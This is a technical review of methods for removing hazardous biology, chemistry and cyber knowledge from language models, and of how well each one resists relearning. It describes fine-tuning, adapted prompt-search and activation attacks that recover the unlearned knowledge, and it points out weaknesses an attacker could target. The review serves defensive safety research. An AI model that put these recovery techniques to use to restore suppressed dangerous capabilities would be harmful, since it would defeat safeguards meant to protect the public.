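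A method can bring the WMDP score close to guessing only if it also stops the model from answering questions about facts that never appeared in the unlearning data. It can do this with little effect on other subjects by training the model to recognise the target subject and disrupt everything about it. A developer who picks the method with the lowest WMDP score and the highest MMLU score is therefore likely to pick one that creates this kind of trigger.

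The choice of benchmark cannot fully explain why RMU fails, because RMU also failed in Deeb and Roger's experiments, where the forget set matched the test. RMU's loss rewards any change that moves activations on the forget set towards a fixed vector, and adding that vector whenever the subject comes up is much easier to learn than removing the facts one by one.

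## Attempts to make unlearning harder to reverse

Fine-tuning easily reverses RMU and NPO, partly because neither method's loss accounts for later attacks. Most proposed fixes simulate an attack, or a small disturbance that resembles one, during training and train the model to keep failing on the forgotten subject. Distillation instead copies the unlearned model's behaviour into new or partly randomised weights.

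A defence can also look strong because nobody has attacked it properly. GCG failed against RMU until Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to the way RMU disturbs the model's activations. The scores below therefore depend heavily on whether the attacker knew about the defence and adapted the attack to it.

### Rehearsing fine-tuning attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts with an ordinary unlearning step that resembles RMU but gives each token its own random target vector and acts on every layer. This step alone lowered the biology score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning raised it again to 61.6% on average. The second stage tries to prevent that recovery:

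1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along the way, measure how uncertain the copy is about hazardous text.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would leave the copy more uncertain.
4. Discard the copy and repeat, 750 times in all.

If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, the objective is

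total loss = λ₁ · average over attacks of *L*(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · retain loss(θ)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. An exact gradient would have to pass back through every step of the simulated attack. TAR avoids this by computing the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it directly to the original ones, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to them.

Tamirisa and colleagues first tried an *L* that rewarded a high prediction loss for the attacker, but the attacker's loss exploded in the first few steps and then quickly fell. They therefore set *L* to the negative of the entropy. The entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, is highest when the model assigns every possible next token the same probability. This choice kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

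They tested the result with 26 fine-tuning attacks on biology and 24 on each of the other subjects. Most of the attacks ran for 500 steps. The general score in the table is the MMLU score excluding subjects related to the unlearned one.

| Subject and method | General score | Before attack | Average after attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 86% |
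| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 91% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% | none |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 75% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 22% |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than RMU, but it lowered the general score by 10.6 points on average. Fluency can fall much more: in Che and colleagues' benchmark, the TAR model scored 1.2 out of 10 for its written answers, compared with 7.8 for the original. The loss was smaller when Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect refusals instead of unlearning. That version scored 6.3 on the same test, down from 8.1.

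#### Obstructing the attacker without erasing the knowledge

In one of the longer attacks on the TAR model, the prediction loss on hazardous text stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps. At a loss of 7, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 1,100. A model that had never read any virology would do much better because it would still know English and ordinary biology. TAR therefore seems to stop the model from learning to predict this kind of text, which is different from removing its knowledge of the subject.

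Another result supports this reading. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out the initial unlearning step, fine-tuning attacks lowered the model's biology score from 47.3% to 35.5%. They also found that when TAR keeps the hazardous score low after an attack, the general score is low too. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is up to the attacker.

A developer may be content if every attacker ends up with a useless model, but an honest user whose training data happens to include hazardous text could break the model in the same way. Unrelated data seems safe, since fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous biology score by only two points.

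#### Attacks outside the rehearsal

The averages in the table don't show which attacks succeeded, and under Łucki and colleagues' working rule, one successful attack is enough to count against a method. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's robustness varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family that includes LoRA, and at some learning rates outside the range used in training. The LoRA weakness matters in practice because LoRA is very common and takes little compute.

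They also describe a two-stage attack that fine-tunes first on harmless text and then on hazardous text. This attack raised the biology score to 58.7% when TAR's training did not include it. After they added a 64-step version to the training, the 500-step version reached only 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch TAR's weaknesses. The result also shows how much an attacker can gain from an attack that the developer did not train against, and developers cannot patch copies already downloaded.

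Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such defences independently in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and warned against relying on them too much. They found that TAR's resistance to attacks of 1,000 steps depended on the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a software fault that left their random seeds without effect, so their test attacks had used only example orders already used in training the model. They also found hazardous text in their retain data, which had made the first TAR models vulnerable to prompting. They retrained the models on cleaned data, and the figures in the table come from the retrained models. After they corrected the seed fault, resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied beyond that.

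Training against longer simulated attacks made the resistance last longer, so a developer can get more protection by using more computing power. But an attacker can respond by training for longer, and can choose the attack after seeing the model.

Tamirisa and colleagues adapted their attacks to TAR to some extent, adding new ones that broke earlier versions of it, but they tested only fine-tuning attacks. Shone and Dunlap found that TAR made some neurons fire hundreds of times more strongly than before, which suggests that an attacker could look for those neurons and reduce their activations.

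### Training against disturbed activations

Simulating 64 steps of fine-tuning for every update is expensive. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, uses a cheaper stand-in. It adds a disturbance **δ** to the model's activations, chosen to undo the unlearning as far as possible, and trains the model to keep the forget loss low anyway. In outline, the objective is

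minimise over θ: [ maximum over ‖**δ**‖ ≤ ε of forget loss(θ, activations + **δ**) ] + α · retain loss(θ)

where ε limits the size of the disturbance. Fine-tuning affects a model's answers by changing its activations, so a model that withstands the worst small change to them might also withstand fine-tuning.

Che and colleagues' benchmark gives no evidence that adding LAT makes RMU harder to reverse. Their best tampering attack raised the biology score of RMU with LAT from 32% to 64%, recovering 84% of the score lost to unlearning, compared with 70% for plain RMU. Prompt attacks did equally well against both. The comparison uses one selected model for each method, and the LAT version started from a higher score, so it may have unlearned less. Che and colleagues did not design their attacks around LAT, and an attacker who did could recover at least as much.

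One likely reason for the failure is that ε limits the size of the disturbances in training, while fine-tuning can move activations much further. The objective also does nothing to remove knowledge from the weights above RMU's edited layers.

### Sharpness-aware NPO

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply the disturbance to the weights instead. They combine NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique that other researchers developed to help models generalise to new data. The objective is

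minimise over θ: [ maximum over ‖**δ**‖ ≤ ρ of *F*(θ + **δ**) ] + λ · *R*(θ)

where *F* is NPO's forget loss, *R* is the retain loss, and **δ** is now a change to the weights. The inner maximum represents an attacker who may move the weights a distance ρ in whichever direction best undoes the unlearning.

For a small ρ, the worst direction is the gradient of *F*. Write **g** for that gradient. Then **δ** = ρ**g**/‖**g**‖, and

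*F*(θ + **δ**) ≈ *F*(θ) + ρ‖**g**‖

SAM therefore moves the weights toward a flat region where the forget loss is low and its gradient is small. An attacker who takes a step of size η along the gradient changes the loss by about η‖**g**‖², so halving the gradient cuts the effect to a quarter. The attacker should therefore need more steps or more data in a flat region.

#### Results on Zephyr

The table shows Fan and colleagues' results converted to accuracy on WMDP biology. The attacker fine-tuned the models on a few examples from the forget set. The recovered shares are calculated by assuming that the original Zephyr scores 64.4%, the figure from Łucki and colleagues.

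| Attack | NPO | Recovered share | NPO with SAM | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | – | 26% | – |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 44% | 30% | 10% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 96% | 41% | 39% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 91% | 50% | 63% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 96% | 55% | 76% |

SAM clearly helped against the smallest attack, but an attack with 60 examples restored most of the lost score. Both models were also badly damaged, scoring 44% (NPO) and 42% (NPO with SAM) on MMLU.

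Other ways of flattening the loss helped too. Averaging the forget loss over random changes to the weights worked as well as SAM against attacks that used 40 examples, but not against longer attacks. SAM also made RMU harder to reverse, though RMU with SAM was still easier to reverse than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues think this is because RMU trains only three layers, while the attacker can change all of them.

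SAM also protected against Łucki and colleagues' adapted prompt search, which recovered a good deal of the unlearned knowledge after plain NPO but none after NPO with SAM. To explain this, Fan and colleagues compared output probabilities token by token. Plain NPO had barely changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, while NPO with SAM had changed them much more.

#### How far the flat region reaches

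Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01, which is a very short distance in a model with 7 billion weights. If fine-tuning changes every weight by one millionth, the model moves by about 0.08, or eight times ρ. An attack therefore soon moves the model outside the region that SAM covers. Raising ρ to 0.1 interfered with the unlearning itself.

The simulated attacker also differs from a real one in that it tries to raise NPO's forget loss, while a real attacker lowers the ordinary prediction loss. Because NPO's gradient shrinks as an answer becomes unlikely, its loss can be flat where the attacker's loss is steep. Fan and colleagues found that the prediction loss around the unlearned models was flatter with SAM, but they plotted it along two random directions, and an attacker follows the steepest one.

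They report no attack tuned to SAM. An attacker who knew about the defence would probably start with larger steps or more examples, and using more examples worked in their own experiments.

#### An inconsistent benefit

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) gave SAM a harder test on Llama-3.1-8B. Following Deeb and Roger's design, Xiao, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on 80% of the facts for up to 100 passes, then tested it on the other 20%. They scored each model by the average probability it gave to the correct letter. On cybersecurity, the NPO model's score recovered to 57.1% without SAM and 57.7% with it, compared with 57.6% for the original model. On biology, the score after the attack was 66.7% without SAM and 61.9% with it, compared with 64.0% for the original model, so nearly all the knowledge came back with or without SAM.

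Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefit as inconsistent. SAM helped more when they combined it with other methods, but one of those gains is doubtful. The results for that combination on cybersecurity and on historical dates are identical in all five columns, which suggests a copying error.

SAM may delay recovery without preventing it, which would reconcile the two studies. On WMDP, Fan and colleagues' attacks used at most 60 examples or three passes. SAM's advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, but not with more passes over the same 20 examples.

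### Moving the change into minor components

Xiao and colleagues propose a different explanation of why relearning is so easy. Their measurements had shown that unlearning mostly moves a model's activations along the few principal components where they vary most, and that relearning reverses these movements first. They derive both patterns from a simplified model in which activations respond linearly to changes in the weights. If σ*ₖ*² is the variance of the activations along component *k*, then after *T* steps of relearning

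share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* σ*ₖ*² *T*)

where *c* is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 2.3% along the second. They also argue that more steps may not help the attacker, because minor components hold details peculiar to each text, and a batch of other texts gives no consistent direction for restoring them.

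Their repair, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant part of each activation before it computes the loss. For RMU, the forget loss becomes

forget loss = average of ‖*P*(**h**) − *c***u**‖²

*c* is again RMU's coefficient, and *P* removes the components of the activation **h** that lie along the average activation and the leading principal components. *P* removes 32 directions in total for cybersecurity and eight for biology.

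They also combined MCU with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier technique that filters the common directions out of each weight update. The table gives scores before and after relearning.

| Method | Cybersecurity before | After | Biology before | After | MMLU (biology version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
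| RMU + SAM | 28.3% | 53.5% | 27.2% | 49.0% | 51.9% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 27.9% | 47.6% | 63.7% |
| RMU + CIR + SAM | 24.7% | 49.2% | 24.2% | 33.0% | 57.2% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 63.5% |

MCU alone lowered RMU's score after relearning by only about one point on each WMDP subject, roughly as much as SAM did. It lowered the score more on historical dates, from 64.3% to 54.9%. If RMU were fragile mainly because of concentration in the dominant components, redirecting the loss should have lowered the scores further.

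The combination with CIR performed much better, cutting the recovered share from 90% for plain RMU to 45% on cybersecurity, and from 62% to 23% on biology, with little loss of general knowledge. The lowest scores came from a method that turns MLP outputs at right angles to their original directions. When this method was used with CIR and MCU, the model recovered to only 31.6% on cybersecurity and 26.4% on biology. Replacing MCU with SAM lowered the cybersecurity score to 28.5% but raised the biology score to 31.4%, so the evidence does not show that MCU is generally better.

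Some of MCU's advantage could come from comparing models that had unlearned different amounts. Xiao and colleagues checked this for the MLP method by comparing saved versions that had nearly equal scores before the attack. MCU still lowered the score after relearning, from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology.

#### An attack aimed at the activations

Xiao and colleagues tested an attack designed with MCU in mind. The attacker has the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned one until its MLP activations match the original's on the training facts. On the held-out facts, a model unlearned using the MLP method with CIR and MCU reached only 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology, while a model unlearned by gradient ascent recovered completely.

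Most defences have been tested less than this, but the attack was not very strong. On cybersecurity, it recovered less from the defended model than ordinary fine-tuning had (28.7% against 31.6%), so the result does not show how much a well-adapted attacker could recover.

They also did not use direction ablation on RMU with MCU. It would be the obvious attack to try, because this version still pushes every hazardous token towards the same vector *c***u**, and a change that is hard to reverse by fine-tuning can still be easy to remove by subtraction.

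### Update-matched unlearning

A model that has become bad at learning anything will also be slow to relearn hazardous knowledge. *Not All Change Is Damage* (October 2026) argues that defences such as TAR can fail to distinguish this general loss of learning ability from specific resistance to relearning hazardous knowledge. The retain loss in these defences measures whether the model still behaves well before an attack, but not whether it can still learn afterwards.

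The paper's own method, update-matched unlearning (UMU), starts from a model that RMU, NPO or another method has already edited. It fine-tunes a copy on the forgotten answers for 20 steps and records the change in the weights, **Δ**, after 5, 10 and 20 steps. It then adds each recorded change to two models, the one it is training and a frozen copy of the unlearned starting model. With θ₀ as the starting weights and *E* as the defence's own adjustment, the loss is the average over the recorded changes of

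*F*(θ₀ + *E* + **Δ**) + λ · KL(outputs of θ₀ + **Δ**, outputs of θ₀ + *E* + **Δ**)

The first term is the forget loss of the original unlearning method, applied after the simulated attack. The second measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ on the retain set. Both models have received the same change, **Δ**, so the loss does not penalise ordinary learning, as it would if the comparison model had not received **Δ**.

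In an experiment with gradient difference on TOFU's fictitious authors, fine-tuning an undefended model on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised the recovery score to 45.4. The undefended model reached 82.0% accuracy when it learned to classify news articles. A defence with the fixed comparison cut recovery to 23.9 but lowered news accuracy to 78.9%. UMU had nearly the same recovery, 25.0, with news accuracy of 85.2%. Testing relearning alone would have shown almost no difference between the two defences.

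#### Results for RMU and NPO

The next table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on FaithUn, a benchmark about real people whom the model knows from pretraining. The attacker retrains the unlearned model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tests it on others. Before unlearning, the model scored 91.9% on the people it was meant to forget and 89.2% on those it should remember.

| Method | Before attack | After 10% | After 30% | After ordinary instructions | Retained knowledge |
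|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0% | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% | 77.8% |
| RMU + UMU | 0% | 15.8% | 24.6% | 5.3% | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0% | 8.5% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 56.3% |
| NPO + SAM | 0% | 11.7% | 12.9% | 9.6% | 50.6% |
| NPO + UMU | 0% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 61.4% |

Adding UMU to RMU cut the share recovered after the larger attack from 82% to 27% and repaired some collateral damage. UMU gave weaker protection on TOFU, where it lowered the score after the same attack from 91.0 to 58.2. On WMDP, the paper combines UMU only with RMU and reports less recovery, with a small loss of retained knowledge.

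The scores of 0% are suspicious because a model that knew nothing about these people would get some multiple-choice questions right by luck. They suggest that the models either gave no valid answers or could still recognise the correct ones and avoid them.

The NPO figures also need checking. On TOFU, the scores for forgotten facts are exactly 0.68 points higher for Qwen3-4B than for Llama, both before any attack and after each of the three attacks, whether NPO is used alone or with SAM or UMU. Adding SAM also lowers the retention score by exactly 5.65 points on both models and both benchmarks. Separate experiments would hardly ever agree this closely. Until someone repeats the experiments, the figures are poor evidence that UMU improves NPO or beats SAM. The RMU rows do not show the same pattern, but errors in the NPO rows would reduce confidence in them too.

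UMU's training simulates only short LoRA attacks. The paper also tested full fine-tuning on TOFU, and UMU still reduced recovery for every method. The paper leaves attacks adapted to UMU for future work. TAR failed against some attacks left out of its training, so the first thing to check would be whether UMU has the same weakness.

### Distillation into new weights

The repairs so far keep the old weights and try to make the knowledge harder to recover. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, found that none of the three families of methods it reviewed produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. Distillation gets closer by discarding the old weights and training a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an unlearned model, the teacher.

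The case for distilling into a randomly initialised model comes from Lee and colleagues' experiment with English and Korean. Even after their bilingual model matched the outputs of an oracle trained only on English, it relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. A randomly initialised student trained to match the same oracle had no such advantage, because its initial weights contained no traces of Korean.

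No oracle exists for hazardous biology, so a developer would have to use a model unlearned with RMU, NPO or a similar method as the teacher. Training a student from random weights also costs a large part of what pretraining costs. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a compromise called UNDO, which damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. In simplified form, the student's starting weights are

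(1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · random noise

The student is the unlearned model when α = 0 and starts untrained when α = 1. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the student then needs more training to regain its other abilities. On small models and artificial tasks, UNDO at its strongest setting matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. Lee and colleagues also found that it made unlearning more robust on WMDP. UNDO still takes far more compute than RMU, which edits a few layers in a few hundred steps.

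Knowing about this defence helps an attacker much less than knowing about the others. TAR and SAM depend on anticipating how the attacker will change the weights, whereas a student that starts from random weights has no suppressed copy of the knowledge to uncover. With partial noise, some of the old weights survive, so an attack designed to exploit them would be a fair test of how large α has to be.

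The teacher's outputs could also leak the unlearned knowledge. An NPO model can give the correct answer a conspicuously low probability, and a student that copies the teacher's probabilities closely enough could learn which answer unlearning had suppressed.

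## Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining

Defences applied to a finished model must deal with weights that already hold the hazardous knowledge. A developer can instead stop the model from learning it, or confine it to weights that are easy to delete. Comparing such models with unlearned ones helps show whether fine-tuning reverses RMU and NPO because of how those two methods work, or would reverse almost any edit made after training.

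### Filtering documents

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. They first used a language model to list key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then screened the rest and removed those it classified as hazardous, which took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For most of the training, however, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms.

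O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models, which had 6.9 billion weights, with an unfiltered one they had edited with circuit breaking. This method, which Che and colleagues tested under the name representation rerouting, makes the model's activations on hazardous text orthogonal to the original ones. O'Brien and colleagues did not test RMU or NPO.

Before any attack, the edited models did better than the filtered ones, scoring closer to guessing on multiple-choice questions. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the biology forget set, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the edited ones withstood. That attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so a determined attacker could go much further.

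Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is clearer evidence of the difference, because the Wikipedia text cannot have taught the models about biological threats.

### What filtering does not stop

A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the two defences complement each other. But no model, even with both defences, withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

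How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right paper could read it without a model. A model might still help by explaining the paper or combining it with others.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When researchers in earlier studies removed toxic text from the training data, some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or compliant, whereas a specialised scientific fact comes from few documents.

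Even for facts, the effect can be small. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Measured against the 25% expected from guessing, that is a reduction of

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

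The filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. The unfiltered model had so little of the targeted knowledge that the experiment provides little evidence about stronger models. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

Their choice of filter also shows how hard hazardous text is to recognise. A classifier based on a large model did best on artificial test documents, but when they used it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data.

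### Filtering tokens

A few useful sentences on a hazardous subject may appear in a document about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trying to preserve knowledge of biology.

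In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but is never trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them.

With the second version of the filter, the largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents instead gave a fraction of about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

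These ratios describe how little the models learned during pretraining, and fine-tuning narrowed the gap much faster. Rathi and Radford counted the medical tokens each model needed to predict medical text as well as the model trained on unfiltered data. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many as a model unlearned with RMU, and the two token-filtered models needed 3 and 13 times as many. The advantage of filtering over RMU therefore depends heavily on how thorough the filtering is.

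### Suppressing knowledge while training continues

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent, the method from which NPO developed. They removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web pages. While pretraining on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. Gradient ascent tends to wreck the general ability of a finished model, but here the model's prediction loss on general text ended only 0.01 above that of a model trained on unfiltered data.

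The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each of the largest models, with about a billion weights, had to be trained on to match the unfiltered model on such papers.

| Method | Tokens needed | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 |

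RMU and gradient ascent started from the same filtered data and used the same amount of medical text, so this is some evidence that edits made during pretraining last longer. But the two methods also have different losses, so timing may not be the only cause. In smaller models, Glarou and Jaggi found that the knowledge was harder to regain when suppression began 60% of the way through pretraining than when it began at the start.

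### Does slow relearning mean real ignorance?

The document-filtered model in the table caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel and far too little text to learn medicine from. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so a filtered model could probably catch up partly by getting used to the style of research papers. Prediction loss can therefore recover well before medical knowledge does. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the document-filtered model, but no worse than the token-filtered one.

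*Deep Ignorance* avoids this problem by testing the models with questions, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges its main conclusion on other grounds. It reports that the filtered model's apparent resistance can be reproduced in the unfiltered model by changing how the weights represent the same calculation, which takes little compute.

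For example, a model that multiplies an input by a trainable weight of 2 could instead multiply it by a fixed 0.1 and a trainable weight of 20. The output would be the same, but if fine-tuning moved the trainable weight by a given amount, the output would change only a tenth as much. The modified model would therefore learn more slowly, even though it contains the same knowledge as the original.

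The filtered models never trained on the removed documents, so this doesn't show that they have hidden knowledge of the subject. But it does mean that slow relearning alone cannot prove a model lacks that knowledge, and that an attacker who adjusts the fine-tuning might overcome the resistance with less training. Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, partly guard against this by choosing the learning rate that restores each model fastest. O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate throughout.

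The same paper argues that it would not be enough for a model to have no information about the removed documents, because it may have related knowledge that helps it learn the subject quickly. Deeb and Roger's standard for unlearning has the same gap, since a model can meet it for every deleted fact and still learn the subject quickly.

### Storing knowledge in removable weights

Filtering depends on finding the hazardous text, and any that it misses trains the whole model. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues developed, sets aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In their Wikipedia model, this part was 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

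- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights.
- For a sample of text labelled as other subjects, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All remaining text trains the whole model as usual.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The resulting model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to regain its biology knowledge, as many as the strictly filtered model and seven times as many as the RMU model. It was slightly worse at general text, which could have slowed its relearning. Later in the attack, its progress matched that of a less strictly filtered model that had started out equally good at general text.

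The method also works when some of the unwanted text is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once labelled text has trained the reserved weights to predict Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too.

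#### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small extra MLP for each subject to every layer. If **h** is the layer's input, the output is

core(**h**) + *m*₁ · module₁(**h**) + *m*₂ · module₂(**h**) + …

where each *m* is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. Virology text always trains the virology module, but trains the shared weights only some of the time. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from one training run, so a vetted laboratory could use a version with virology while everyone else gets one without it.

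Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a topic as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. In a small model trained on children's stories, the ratio for deleted topics was 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering, rising to 0.86 and 0.87 after fine-tuning on those topics. A model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, recovered to 0.98.

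They found the same pattern in a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With half the labels missing, GRAM did much better than filtering. In a model with 400 million weights, the ratio for the deleted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

The attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, and the comparison did not include RMU or NPO. Still, together with the circuit-breaking results, it suggests that edits made after training are often easy to reverse. None of these comparisons tested NPO, so how far it falls short of filtering is unknown.

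### Results at larger scale

The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, about 20 times as many as Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model. Like Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues measured only how well models predict text. Nobody has yet worked out how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

The trend with model size is encouraging so far. With both GRAM and filtering, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also finds that filtering tends to affect larger models more, though its models were trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text.

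But these are relative measures. Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Rathi and Radford add that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples left in its training data.

### Entangled knowledge

Removing a subject during pretraining can also weaken the model's knowledge of related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model, the loss on medical questions rose by 1.27 compared with the unfiltered model. It also rose by 0.44 on biology questions, which the filter was supposed to spare, but by only 0.03 on general questions. Adding gradient ascent raised the medical increase to 4.09 and the biology increase to 0.59.

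GRAM makes the trade-off adjustable. In the experiments on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often text on the removable topics also trained the shared weights.

| Text on removable topics trains shared weights | General topics | Deleted topics | Deleted topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The shared weights learn something generally useful from that text, and the model keeps it after the modules are removed. Blocking this learning removes the knowledge more cleanly but makes the model somewhat worse.

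Keeping a dangerous ability out of a model is harder when the ability is a combination of harmless ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model working out a dangerous synthesis from harmless chemistry, which is a problem for filtering as much as for unlearning. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* accepts that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

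### Cost and timing

| Approach | When the developer must choose it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| RMU or NPO | After training | A short fine-tuning run |
| Document filtering | Before training | Less than 1% extra compute for the classifier, and a full training run for each version |
| Selective gradient masking | Before training | About 5% more compute for the same general ability |
| GRAM | Before training | About the same compute as one ordinary run, but a larger and more complex model |

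Filtering adds little cost if a developer is already going to train a model. It becomes expensive when different users need different knowledge, because five versions of a model would need five filtered training runs. GRAM produces all five in one run, but a developer who releases the weights must first delete the hazardous modules, because anyone who downloads the weights could switch those modules on.

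None of these methods can help with a model that already exists. If testers find a hazardous ability after training, the developer can apply RMU or NPO immediately, or distil the model, which takes more compute, but filtering or GRAM would mean pretraining again. Adding the missing subject back to a filtered model for trusted users is easier. Rathi and Radford found that most of filtering's effect comes early in training, so a developer could do this fairly efficiently.
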